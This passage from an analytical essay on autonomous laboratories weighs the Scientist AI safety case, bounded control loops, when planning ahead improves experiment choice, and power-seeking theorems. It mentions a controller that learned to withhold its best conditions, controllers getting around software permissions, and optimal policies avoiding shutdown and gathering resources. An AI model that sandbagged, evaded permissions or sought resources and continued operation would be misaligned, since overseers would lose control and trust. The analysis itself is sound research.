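Bengio and colleagues also propose asking the AI questions about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. Otherwise, a system rewarded for information might plan to tamper with its source, for example by adjusting an instrument so that the readings look more decisive. Finally, a second copy of the Scientist AI can estimate the chance that an answer will cause harm, and withhold the answer if the chance is too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without law and regulation.

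Proponents of Scientist AI offer many laboratories the simpler option of accepting some agency but keeping it narrow. For example, a system could operate a drug-discovery robot, with its knowledge and actions limited to that job and a Scientist AI checking its proposals. Defending this option means accepting that queries combined with a laboratory can make an agent, and arguing that this agent is too limited to be very dangerous.

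LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs the science, has continued the work with a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case. Its central requirement is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A laboratory can still give the predictor a new result as context for the next question, or add it to the dataset for a later training run, but it can't reward the predictor because a campaign went well. The rule would exclude rewarding follow-up campaigns, the careless choice that taught the two-dial controller to hold back its best conditions.

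Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can yet compute either quantity directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many separate errors that all support the same harmful plan. The argument for a small C is that training has no signal pointing toward such plans. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends almost entirely on those two arguments.

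Bengio and colleagues (2026) also address the objection that a competitive system must run experiments and use tools. They reply that separate code, called a scaffold, can take the actions and be inspected by people, while the predictor stays free of goals. However, the theorem does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, and in a self-driving laboratory the scaffold sends instructions to the robots. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions as a current research direction.

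The guardrail also checks only one answer at a time, so many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of twenty answers multiplied the odds of a laboratory accident by 1.1, and the effects compounded, the odds would rise nearly sevenfold. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that someone has to check or assume. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, which resembles what campaign limits already do with samples and money.

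*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, emphasises that the system neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. This is reassuring about the system's goals, but it also means that somebody else has to decide when the existing data is not enough and a question deserves an experiment.

### Autonomy as a bounded control loop

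Some laboratory scientists define autonomy as bounded from the start. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes it as a "bounded control loop" in which scientists set the goals and constraints. Agents help plan and coordinate the experiments, and instruments carry them out and produce evidence that software can check. People verify and interpret the results and keep control of consequential decisions.

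Hung and colleagues' scale, by contrast, gives its top level to laboratories where people step in only if necessary. Under the newer definition, a laboratory that chose its own goals would no longer count as autonomous. A closed loop can meet that definition only if some of the human checking happens between campaigns or at set points within them. If a biologist has to interpret every result before the next experiment can begin, the biologist is effectively the controller.

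The case for keeping people involved is that biological experiments can fail without any visible sign. Contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual changes and ambiguous instructions can all ruin a sound plan. Suppose a robot swaps two plates of cells on the third day. The readings look clean, and the controller spends the next five rounds improving the dose of the wrong drug. Checking for such errors is part of getting the right answer. A laboratory that stopped checking to save time might only produce wrong answers faster, which is a better reason for restraint than a general worry about AI.

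However, defining a bounded loop doesn't ensure that laboratories will keep to the definition. A laboratory might at first have a scientist approve every purchase, then only purchases above $500, and then only a monthly total. Each change could be sensible, and the laboratory could describe its loop as bounded throughout. To address this, the proposal puts verification first. Laboratories would move toward autonomy in stages, starting where it is most appropriate and holding back elsewhere. Any increase in a system's authority would depend on evidence that the laboratory can check its results, not just on people being used to the system.

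That is a good rule for deciding when to trust a loop, but it may not keep people in the loop. As instruments get better at producing evidence that software can check, a laboratory has less need for a person to check it. The lasting role for people would then be choosing goals and constraints, which Hung and colleagues' respondents also wanted to keep.

### What the bounded side must show

The bounded side has to show that boundaries cost little and that they hold.

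The loss from a boundary is the difference between the best research a laboratory can do within it and the best it could do without it. A controller restricted to a poor solvent gets a lower yield than it would with a better solvent. But a chemist can change the solvent herself, and then the laboratory loses only the time she takes to notice the problem and act. Advocates of bounded loops can therefore accept that controllers with more available actions sometimes do better, provided that people are good at noticing when a limit has started to matter. They also have to show that laboratories lose little by dividing research into short tasks, since a controller that sees only one task may miss a plan whose benefits appear three campaigns later.

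Whether a boundary holds depends first on the people who can remove it. Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent when somebody connects its output to a robot, and the adapter Barak describes would take little work to add. A laboratory gains less by removing a quick review than a slow one, so keeping reviews quick helps the boundary last.

Whether a research loop stays bounded also depends on the controller. If the robot has no solvent line, the controller can't change the solvent, whatever its goals are. A software permission gives less protection, because a capable controller might find a way around it. Even if the permission is easy to set up, that doesn't help when training has given the controller a reason to look for a way around it.

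## Does choosing experiments well require planning far ahead?

The argument that drift will occur starts from the claim that planning ahead leads to better choices of experiments. If so, laboratories that want better results will favour controllers with more agency. Machine-learning researchers have studied this claim separately from concerns about agency, because it matters even for a controller that only picks samples from a list. Whether planning ahead helps depends largely on whether the result of one experiment can make another more valuable.

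### Experiment choice as a sequential decision

Suppose a controller has k experiments left. The state of the campaign is D, the data collected so far. A candidate experiment x will give a result y, which the controller doesn't know yet, although its statistical model gives a probability for each possible result. Running x may bring an immediate gain, and it also adds data that can improve later choices. The value of the best possible campaign from this point is

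V(D, k) = max over x of { g(x, D) + E[ V(D + (x, y), k − 1) ] }

where g(x, D) is the expected immediate gain from x, E is the average over the possible results, and D + (x, y) is the data with the new result added. With no experiments left, V is zero. Mathematicians call this a Bellman equation. When only one experiment remains, the second term vanishes and the best choice is whatever has the largest immediate gain. Otherwise the controller has to work backwards from the end of the campaign.

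The gain depends on the objective. In the catalyst campaign it is how much a new yield exceeds the best so far, and in a drug search it might be one point for each active compound. A one-step rule, also called a greedy or myopic rule, leaves out the second term. It may still be used to choose hundreds of experiments, but it scores each one as if it were the last.

### Ten families of samples

A small example shows how ignoring the second term can reduce the number of hits. A laboratory wants as many hits as possible and has ten families of samples. Every sample in one family is a hit and the other nine families contain no hits, but the laboratory does not know which family is the good one. It also has a stock of unrelated samples, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being a hit. It can run a diagnostic test that is never a hit itself but reveals the good family.

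With one experiment left, an unrelated sample yields 0.3 hits on average, a sample from a random family yields 0.1, and the diagnostic yields none, so the greedy choice of an unrelated sample is correct. With two experiments left, two unrelated samples yield 0.6 hits on average, while the diagnostic followed by a sample from the good family yields exactly one.

With three experiments left, the greedy rule tests three unrelated samples and averages 0.9 hits. A planner runs the diagnostic first and then collects two certain hits. In the formula, the diagnostic has an immediate gain of 0 and a continuation value of 2, for a total of 2. An unrelated sample totals only 1.3, with an immediate gain of 0.3 and a continuation value of 1, because the planner could still run the diagnostic second. The gap widens as the budget grows. With twenty experiments and a large enough family, the greedy rule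 averages 6 hits and the planner gets 19.

The exploration bonus in the rule μ + κσ doesn't help here, because the diagnostic is certain not to be a hit, so its σ is zero. A rule that scored experiments by what they reveal about the good family would choose the diagnostic without any planning, much as the generator in the Scientist AI proposal would. But it would also choose the diagnostic when only one experiment was left. To get both cases right, a rule has to account for the remaining budget.

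### Why laboratories mostly use one-step rules

Exact planning quickly becomes impossible because the planner has to consider every choice, every result, and every later choice that could follow. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, estimate that this takes about (2n)^k steps of computation for n candidates with two possible results each and k experiments left. With 100 candidates, that is 8 million steps for three experiments and about 10²³ for ten. They say that exact look-ahead rarely gets beyond three experiments on typical problems, even when the software discards most candidates early.

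Their formula assumes that every sample is either a hit or a miss, but yields and temperatures vary continuously. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery Through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for scientists, describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 variables, with each round of experiments taking days to weeks.

Most laboratories therefore settle for one-step rules, which take little computation, are easy to program and are usually good enough. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes a similar compromise in adaptive experiments on human participants. Planning whole sequences of experiments works better in the long run but is hard to compute, so researchers traditionally use rules that force some exploration, for instance by occasionally trying a treatment that looks inferior.

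### Diminishing returns favour the greedy rule

For some problems, there is a proof that the greedy rule can't do very badly. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify the condition as a form of diminishing returns. Let Δ(x | D) be the expected gain from experiment x given data D. A problem is adaptive submodular if

Δ(x | D) ≥ Δ(x | D′) whenever D′ contains all of D and possibly more

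This means that further observations never make an experiment more valuable. Suppose an engineer places sensors one at a time to cover a field, and each may turn out to be broken. As the working sensors cover more of the field, a new sensor at a given spot adds less area, and nothing the engineer learns can make it add more.

If the problem also satisfies a second condition, that an extra experiment never lowers the expected value, the greedy rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best possible policy. (A policy is a rule that turns the data so far into the next choice.)

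The reasoning is short. Suppose the best policy with k experiments is worth OPT. Because of diminishing returns, that policy's experiments can't close the gap between the greedy rule's current value and OPT unless at least one of them is worth a k-th of the gap now. The greedy rule picks the most valuable experiment available, so it closes at least a k-th of the gap on average. After k experiments, the remaining gap is at most

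(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT

which is always less than OPT/e. With twenty experiments the greedy rule is sure of 64 per cent of OPT, and with three it is sure of 70 per cent. These are minimum figures, and the rule often does better. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent for this whole class of problems.

Diagnosis has the same structure. If each test rules out some hypotheses, the total probability ruled out shows diminishing returns, so always choosing the test expected to rule out the most is a nearly optimal way to find the right hypothesis. Finding a melting point by halving the range is an example. Gwern's argument for letting a controller choose its own data relies on gains of this kind, and here a rule that looks only one step ahead already achieves them.

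The ten-family example does not have diminishing returns. Before the diagnostic, a sample from family 4 yields an average of 0.1 hits. If the diagnostic points to family 4, the same sample yields a full hit. The greedy rule gets only 45 per cent of the planner's result, well below the 70 per cent that diminishing returns would guarantee. The gap is much wider when hits are rarer. With 1,000 families and a 1 per cent hit rate among the unrelated samples, the greedy rule averages 0.03 hits from three experiments, while the planner still gets two.

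They can also fail in ordinary optimisation. Suppose the catalyst controller, whose best yield so far is 61 per cent, tries a point near the hot, heavily loaded corner and gets 60 per cent. The best yield hasn't improved, but the prediction for the corner might rise from 55 ± 12 to 61 ± 8, which would raise the corner's expected improvement from 2.4 to 3.2 points. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore doesn't cover the catalyst campaign, although a greedy rule may still work well there.

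Whether planning far ahead helps depends largely on the data. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) studies how to choose the next measurement before making a prediction, such as which test to give a patient. It finds that choosing one step at a time is close to optimal when each measurement contributes separate information. One-step rules do well on many of the field's datasets. Planners have the advantage on datasets that researchers built around delayed interactions between measurements, which shows that planning can matter but not that it often does.

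### The hidden treasure

Without diminishing returns, there may be no good guarantee for any practical method. Jiang and colleagues (2017) study active search, in which a controller tests samples from a fixed list to find as many hits as possible within a budget. They prove that no polynomial-time policy (one whose computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any constant fraction of the hits the optimal policy finds, whether 63 per cent or 1 per cent.

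The proof constructs such problems. The list contains a large "treasure" of hits, and a small secret set of samples encodes its location. Hits are very rare outside the treasure. In a simplified version, the secret set is ten of 1,000 samples, and the results of all ten together reveal where the treasure is, while the results of any nine reveal nothing.

The optimal policy can find the secret set before running any experiments, because its statistical model already contains the information it needs. It uses the model to compute what would follow from each possible combination of results, until it finds ten samples whose results would change the predictions. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten samples from 1,000, which is too many for an efficient policy to search, so it has almost no chance of finding the right ones.

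Earlier work by Garnett and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues extend, shows that a policy that plans a given number of steps ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans further. For example, a two-step planner can miss a large reward that takes three steps to reach.

Two obvious remedies don't remove the difficulty. One is to run a cheap preliminary test, such as a simulation. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) shows that even a cheap test that is always right doesn't help an efficient policy with these problems, unless the laboratory can run exponentially many such tests. The other is to give less credit for repeated discoveries of the same kind, as a drug company might if it already had fifty similar compounds. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2023) proves that the same impossibility holds in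 this case. Giving less credit for repeats doesn't guarantee Golovin and Krause's condition, which is about how observations change the expected value of an experiment. Even if a second hit is worth half as much as the first, the diagnostic can still turn an unlikely hit into a certain one.

The impossibility result is weaker support for far-sighted controllers than it first appears. It concerns the worst case, and few real collections of molecules are likely to have hits that can be located only by first finding a secret set of samples. It also applies to efficient planners as much as to greedy rules. The theorem assumes that the policy learns about the samples only by querying the model for probabilities. It would therefore not apply to a controller that used knowledge of the subject to guess where to look for the secret set, as an experienced chemist sometimes might, and such a controller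 would not necessarily plan any further ahead.

### Gains on real datasets

Jiang and colleagues also designed a practical planner, called efficient nonmyopic search, which relies on one simplification. For each candidate, it considers both possible results and updates the model for each. It then assumes that the controller has to spend the whole remaining budget at once, in a single batch. The best batch is just the samples with the highest probabilities of being hits, so the score is

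score(x) = P(x is a hit) + E[ sum of the k − 1 highest probabilities after x ]

With three experiments left in the ten-family example, the diagnostic scores 0 + 2 = 2 and an unrelated sample scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the planner runs the diagnostic first. With one experiment left, the second term is zero because no later experiments remain, so the planner tests an unrelated sample. The value assigned to exploring falls as the experiments run out, without anyone having to choose a value of κ.

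Jiang and colleagues tested the planner by replaying searches on databases in which the targets were already known. The planner's largest gain was on a network of 39,788 computer science papers, where the targets were the 2,190 papers from one conference. With 500 queries, the planner found 189 targets on average, compared with 155 for a two-step rule and 141 for the greedy rule. For the first 80 queries, the planner had found fewer than either rule because it was still exploring.

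The gains were smaller in the scientific datasets. Among 118,678 alloys, of which about 4 per cent could form a metallic glass, 500 queries found 466 glass-formers with the planner and 450 with the greedy rule. The greedy rule was already right nine times out of ten, which left little room for improvement. In searches for compounds active against 120 biological targets, the planner found 303 on average and the greedy rule found 289. With a different way of describing the molecules, the figures were 276 and 255. These improvements of 4 to 8 per cent would be useful to a drug company, but would be unlikely to force it to redesign its laboratory around long-range planning.

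Planning matters more when results come back in batches, as they do when a robot processes a plate of 96 compounds at once. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) compared policies on ten of the drug searches, again with 500 tests each. When compounds were tested one at a time, the greedy rule found 270 active compounds and the planner found 295, or 9 per cent more. In batches of 100, the greedy rule found 208 and the best planner found 264, or 27 per cent more. The greedy rule tends to fill a batch with similar compounds, while the planner selects a more varied set.

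In the same searches, the greedy rule found 62 more active compounds when it chose tests one at a time instead of in batches of 100. Adding planning to single tests yielded another 25. Faster feedback therefore helped more than twice as much as planning in these searches, and a laboratory could get most of the available improvement by giving faster feedback to a controller that doesn't plan ahead.

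### How far ahead is too far?

A planner uses its model to simulate future results, so it depends on the model more than a greedy rule does. Jiang and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that looking ahead may hurt if the model is wrong.

In the ten-family example, planning ahead can work even with quite a bad model. Suppose the planner doesn't know that the diagnostic sometimes names the wrong family. When that happens, a planner with three experiments would test one sample from the named family, see it fail, and use its last experiment on an unrelated sample. It would still beat the greedy rule on average unless the diagnostic was wrong more than about 65 per cent of the time. Plans that depend on a longer chain of tests tolerate less error. If finding the good family took five tests in a row, each right 80 per cent of the time, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

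*Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (Yue and Al Kontar, 2020) studies this trade-off for rollout, a common way of approximating long plans. For each candidate experiment, rollout simulates what would happen if a simple rule made the next few choices, then picks the candidate with the best simulated results. Yue and Al Kontar prove that, for a suitable simple rule, rollout does at least as well on average as the rule itself. However, the proof takes the model's predictions as given.

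They then ran the method 30 times on each of five standard test functions and measured how much of the gap between the best starting value and the true maximum it closed. A one-step rule called knowledge gradient closed 79 to 82 per cent of the gap. Rollout with a fixed horizon of two steps did better on four of the five functions. With a fixed horizon of five steps, it closed only 65 to 70 per cent, worse than the one-step rule on every function. Yue and Al Kontar attribute the decline to model errors that accumulate with each simulated step.

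Their own method chooses a new horizon at every turn and looks further ahead only while the estimated benefit exceeds the estimated error. It covered 86 or 87 per cent on all five functions, usually with short horizons. These functions have only two or three variables, so the figures may not carry over to a laboratory with ten. *FigBO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this point. It adds a look-ahead term to expected improvement, and on simulated problems with two, four and six variables it reached good solutions much faster than its competitors. The advantage weakened with twelve variables, even though the statistical model matched the simulated problems perfectly.

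The cost of an experiment also affects how far ahead it is worth planning. When the chemist charged her optimiser for each experiment, it stopped as soon as the next one was expected to gain less than it cost. That decision looks only one step ahead, so it could be a mistake if the next experiment would lead to something much better. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such decisions are mistakes. Its controller tunes machine-learning models, is charged for each additional bit of training, and can switch between candidates at any time.

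Vu and colleagues reduced 840 cases in which the one-step rule had stopped to problems small enough to solve exactly, each with three candidates and two more training steps per candidate. Under the statistical model, stopping was optimal in 72.5 per cent of these cases, and in 89.8 per cent it lost less than the cost of one training step. Stopping was optimal in 84 per cent of cases at the two highest costs and 68 per cent at the lower ones. The one-step rule would look somewhat worse on the full problems, because reducing them removed options that might have justified continuing.

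On records of real training runs, a two-step correction clearly helped in two of 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, both with cheap training steps, and clearly hurt in three. This makes sense because when a plan pays off only after two experiments, its benefit must outweigh the cost of both. If the same holds in laboratories, a controller has less reason to plan far ahead when each experiment is a week-long synthesis than when it is a one-second simulation.

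### Planning ahead without being general

A very small system can plan over a hundred experiments, so the task doesn't require a powerful and broadly capable one. In *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) trained a neural network to copy the choices of efficient nonmyopic search, a method that becomes slow when the list of samples is very long. The network has five hidden layers of 8, 16, 32, 16 and 8 artificial neurons. With one score as its output, it has about 1,400 adjustable numbers, whereas a large language model has billions.

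For each sample, the network receives four inputs: its probability of being a hit, the number of experiments left, the sum of its nearest neighbours' hit probabilities, and how similar those neighbours are to it. In training, the network ran searches on small artificial problems, and the original planner supplied the choice it would have made in each situation the network reached. The researchers added these choices to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the process 50 times.

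The trained network adjusts its choices to the budget. In one demonstration, it could choose from a small cluster of samples that were 90 per cent likely to be hits, or from larger clusters with lower probabilities. With ten experiments left it went to the small cluster, and with more it moved to the larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues then tested it on six kinds of search, with 100 experiments each. The average numbers of hits were:

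| Search | Greedy rule | Original planner | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing images | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glasses | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drug compounds (about 100,000) | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Drug-like molecules (1.5 million) | 11.2 | too slow to run | 15.5 |
| Drug compounds (6.7 million) | 36.9 | too slow to run | 39.8 |

The network kept most of the planner's advantage except on metallic glasses, where the planner had little advantage. On the list of 6.7 million molecules, the network took 37 minutes per choice, compared with an estimated ten hours for the original planner. The clothing search shows that planning can matter a lot when the hits form separate groups. Its targets were three types of garment, and a greedy search tends to get stuck in the first group it finds.

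An uncertainty bonus was not a substitute for planning ahead in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of the rule μ + κσ with three settings, and none beat the plain greedy rule on any of the six searches. When hits are rare, the samples with the most uncertain results are also the most likely to be hits, so the bonus barely changes the order of testing.

The network is general in the sense that it handled disease maps, clothing and molecules without retraining, but in each case someone had already turned the problem into a list of samples, a measure of similarity and a count of hits. The network has no information about what a molecule is, and it can only choose samples from the list. It can't order a compound that isn't listed, question whether the assay works or decide that the search is pointless. It has more agency than the greedy rule, because it reliably gives up hits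 now to get more later, but it has no more authority and could not do any other kind of work.

The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that planning ahead sometimes helps in choosing experiments. It helps when some experiments are valuable mainly for what they reveal, and the gain can be large. In the drug and alloy searches with prompt feedback, the gain was usually under 10 per cent, and planning far ahead with an unreliable model did harm. Where planning helps, a laboratory can add it to a narrow controller, which removes one reason for choosing a general agent.

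A planner of this kind can choose only from options that someone has thought of and given it. If the diagnostic test is missing from the list in the ten-family example, even the best plan for three experiments averages 0.9 hits, the same as the greedy rule.

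## Does a fixed scientific goal reward more tools, access and resources?

In the ten-family example, adding the diagnostic test to the list would raise a planner's average from 0.9 hits to two without changing the goal. According to the argument for drift, such gains are normal, and a controller does better with more tools, more access and a bigger budget whatever its scientific goal.

*Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware–Software Harness* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this principle. Its agents rewrite the software and measurement procedures of an optical experiment while the goal stays fixed. The goal is to match a target colour as seen through augmented-reality glasses when background light also comes through the lenses. An iPad supplies the background, the glasses add their own light, and an instrument measures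 the combined spectrum.

The first version of the glasses software could only play colours from a catalogue. The agents added a command that shows any mixture of red, green and blue and holds it while the instrument takes a reading. The controller could then choose from about 16.8 million colours.

### The access gap

Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on how far the final colour can be from the target. It uses three quantities. The physical floor L is the smallest error that the equipment could reach with any command at all. The access gap δ is the extra error that arises because the system can't issue the best command. The model error ε is the largest mistake the system's model makes in predicting the colour that an available command will produce. If the controller always picks the command with the best predicted match, then

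L ≤ final error ≤ L + δ + 2ε

The model error counts twice because it can make a poor command look up to ε better than it is and the best available command look up to ε worse.

Suppose the floor is 1, the gap is 6 and the model error is 1.5. The final error can be as high as 1 + 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 10. A perfect model would leave an error of 7, which further measurement would not reduce. Full access with the same model would lower the maximum to 4, so here the goal rewards wider access more than better predictions. If the gap is 1 and the model error is 4, the maximum is again 10, but a perfect model would leave an error of 2, while full access would lower the maximum only to 9.

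Wider access can also raise the model error. Because ε is the worst mistake over all available commands, adding commands can't reduce it unless the model improves too. Suppose the model had learned only from catalogue colours, and its worst mistake over the full range was 5 instead of 1.5. Full access would then give a ceiling of 11, above the original 10. Gwern's superset proof leaves out this loss. The ceiling is an upper bound, so the actual error could be much lower in either case.

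The bound also shows that more access can stop bringing any reward. Once the system can issue every command the equipment allows, the gap is zero, and only different equipment can lower the floor. According to Zhu and colleagues, the new command closed the gap completely for a fixed brightness and a fixed patch of the display. The gap was already zero for any target that the old catalogue could match as well as the equipment allowed.

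In Zhu and colleagues' main demonstration, the system twice measured the result and adjusted the colour, reducing the difference from the target from 19.756 to 5.315 and then to 1.211, where zero is a perfect match. All three settings used the new command, so the fall measures the benefit of feedback and not of wider access alone. To isolate the value of access, they would have had to compare the best match from the old catalogue with the best match from the new command. The result also comes from one target in one arrangement of the equipment. In a separate test, all five targets improved and the median difference fell from 9.377 to 1.882.

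Still, the feedback loop could not display its corrections without the new command. The argument for access here is that it made the loop possible, but the experiment doesn't quantify that contribution.

### What one more experiment is worth

The argument about budgets is simpler. Suppose a controller has finished its twenty catalyst experiments and the chemist gives it a twenty-first. The best yield so far can't fall, and it will rise if the new recipe beats it. If W(k) is the average result of a campaign with k experiments, then

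W(k + 1) − W(k) ≥ 0

for any controller that makes the same first k choices either way. This holds even for one that chooses at random, and the difference is positive whenever the extra experiment has some chance of an improvement. Whether the improvement is worth the catalyst and the robot's time is a separate matter.

The gain from an extra experiment depends on the controller. In the ten-family example, a third experiment raises the greedy rule's average from 0.6 hits to 0.9 and the planner's from one to two. If that experiment costs as much as half a hit is worth, a laboratory should pay for it only if it has the planner. Planning ahead can therefore raise the value of resources, which links the first two claims in the case for drift.

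Better choices can also reduce the value of extra resources, because a good controller may finish the job early. Once ten well-chosen measurements have found a melting point to within a degree, further measurements add little. A fixed plan that works up one degree at a time may need 900 measurements to reach the same precision.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real chemical data in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They replayed earlier measurements of 28 small reactions to a language-model agent that chose which samples to inject into the measuring instrument. The agent reached the highest-yielding reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It identified that reaction in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, so by this measure a ninth injection gave it no benefit. A random order would still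 have a 71 per cent chance of missing the best reaction after eight injections.

Real agents may also spend a larger budget badly. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), the agents' research task is to improve a smaller AI model by writing training data, running training jobs and testing the results. Each agent can see its budget, and outside software enforces it. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000 in four cases. Scores rose in three, but two of the gains were under three percentage points. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower.

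These were single runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. The results also don't contradict the inequality, because an agent with $1,000 may make different choices from the start. But none of the four runs used up its budget, and across the original runs at $500, agents spent between 6.5 and 83 per cent of theirs. An agent that can see it has money left doesn't necessarily spend it or look for more.

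Planning uses resources too, but most comparisons of controllers leave them out. *CADAQUES* (2026), a software design for automated discovery, can count the resources used to choose an experiment against the same budget as the experiment itself. If planning used up the budget for one of the three experiments in the ten-family example, the planner would average one hit from the remaining two, barely more than the greedy rule's 0.9 from three. A language model that uses a lot of computing for every decision could lose its advantage in the same way.

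### Instrumental goals

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the general version of the argument, that some instrumental goals are useful to almost any agent. Bostrom argued that attaining these goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes acquiring tools and resources among these goals. Staying in operation is another. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

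Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of this thesis as theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A simplified case shows how the theorems work. A controller can finish a campaign with solvent A, or open a cabinet that holds solvents B and C and finish with either. The three solvents are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in an unspecified order, so there are six ways to assign the points. In four of them the best solvent is in the cabinet, so opening the cabinet is the best move for two-thirds of the possible goals.

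Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern holds much more widely. Suppose the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with only the labels changed. If the two sets are suitably separate, the action with more outcomes is best for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other action. Shutdown usually leads to a single state with no way out, so many rearrangements favour avoiding it, for the same reason that they favour the cabinet.

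They define the power of a state s as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the best total reward obtainable from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front converts the total to an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a state that leads to one permanent outcome has a power of 1/2, while a state that offers a choice of two has a power of 2/3.

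With n outcomes to choose from, the figure is n/(n + 1), so the second outcome adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01. Other assumptions about rewards would give other figures, but the definition doesn't require each new option to be as valuable as the last. A laboratory with nine usable solvents might gain very little from a tenth.

The theorems assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe it fully and chooses perfectly, and that the sets of outcomes match in a specific way. These are strong conditions, and real laboratories meet none of them exactly, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to more realistic cases. They only conjecture the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, while the theorems count all rearrangements of the rewards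 equally.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for many goals from his claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict that an agent will pursue resources, one has to know what else it values and how much it would give up for them. Thorstad mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is a far stronger claim than the laboratory argument needs. But his distinction also applies to small resources, since a research system won't necessarily try to get a bottle of solvent just because it would be useful.

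A second objection is that the theorem's result depends on how outcomes are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there and never leaving. In the solvent example, suppose the controller could finish with solvent A and save its report under any of a thousand file names. If each file name counted as a separate outcome, most rearrangements would favour finishing with A over opening the cabinet, even though the chemistry would be unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, and that requires some knowledge of the goal.

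Thorstad also argues that counting rearrangements of an agent's values does little to predict what that particular agent will do. A controller that values only solvent A leaves the cabinet shut, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it open the door. The count is relevant only if training could easily have produced one of those other sets of values.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, using a framework that assumes less about goals and environments than Turner and colleagues do. But he also proves that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. A laboratory might have to choose between two weeks on an X-ray instrument and a cabinet of new solvents. Neither gives more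 power in general, because the better choice depends on what the laboratory is trying to find out. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. A system that buys lab supplies is far from that position.

The theorems describe what to expect when the goal is unknown, so they help less when the scientific goal is fixed. A chemist who has set yield as the goal can find out directly whether other solvents would raise it. Zhu and colleagues' bound is more useful to her because it concerns the goal she has set. The theorems become more relevant if she suspects that training has given the controller a goal she didn't choose.

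### Constant budgets and budgets a controller can change

Whether a controller pursues a useful resource depends partly on the actions available to it. When a controller plans a campaign with k experiments left, it compares the possible next experiments. A larger k would give a better result, but none of its choices changes k, so it treats the budget as a constant. The catalyst optimiser will choose the same temperature for its twentieth and last experiment whether a twenty-first would be worthless or would double the yield.

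The pressure then falls on the people who design and fund the system. A laboratory head who sees that every extra experiment gives the planner another hit has good reason to pay for more. If solvents limit the yield, she has a reason to buy a robot that handles them. The system may gain much wider authority this way, even if the controller never pursues it.

Now suppose the controller can buy another experiment at a price p, measured in hits. With k experiments left and data D, a planner should buy if

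V(D, k + 1) − V(D, k) > p

where V is the value of the best possible campaign from that point. In the ten-family example, a planner with two experiments left would buy a third at any price below one hit. The greedy rule would never buy one. A purchase isn't itself a hit, so the rule scores it at zero or less and passes over it just as it passed over the diagnostic test. The pressure acts on the controller directly only if it can make the purchase and can also look past it to the experiments it would pay for.

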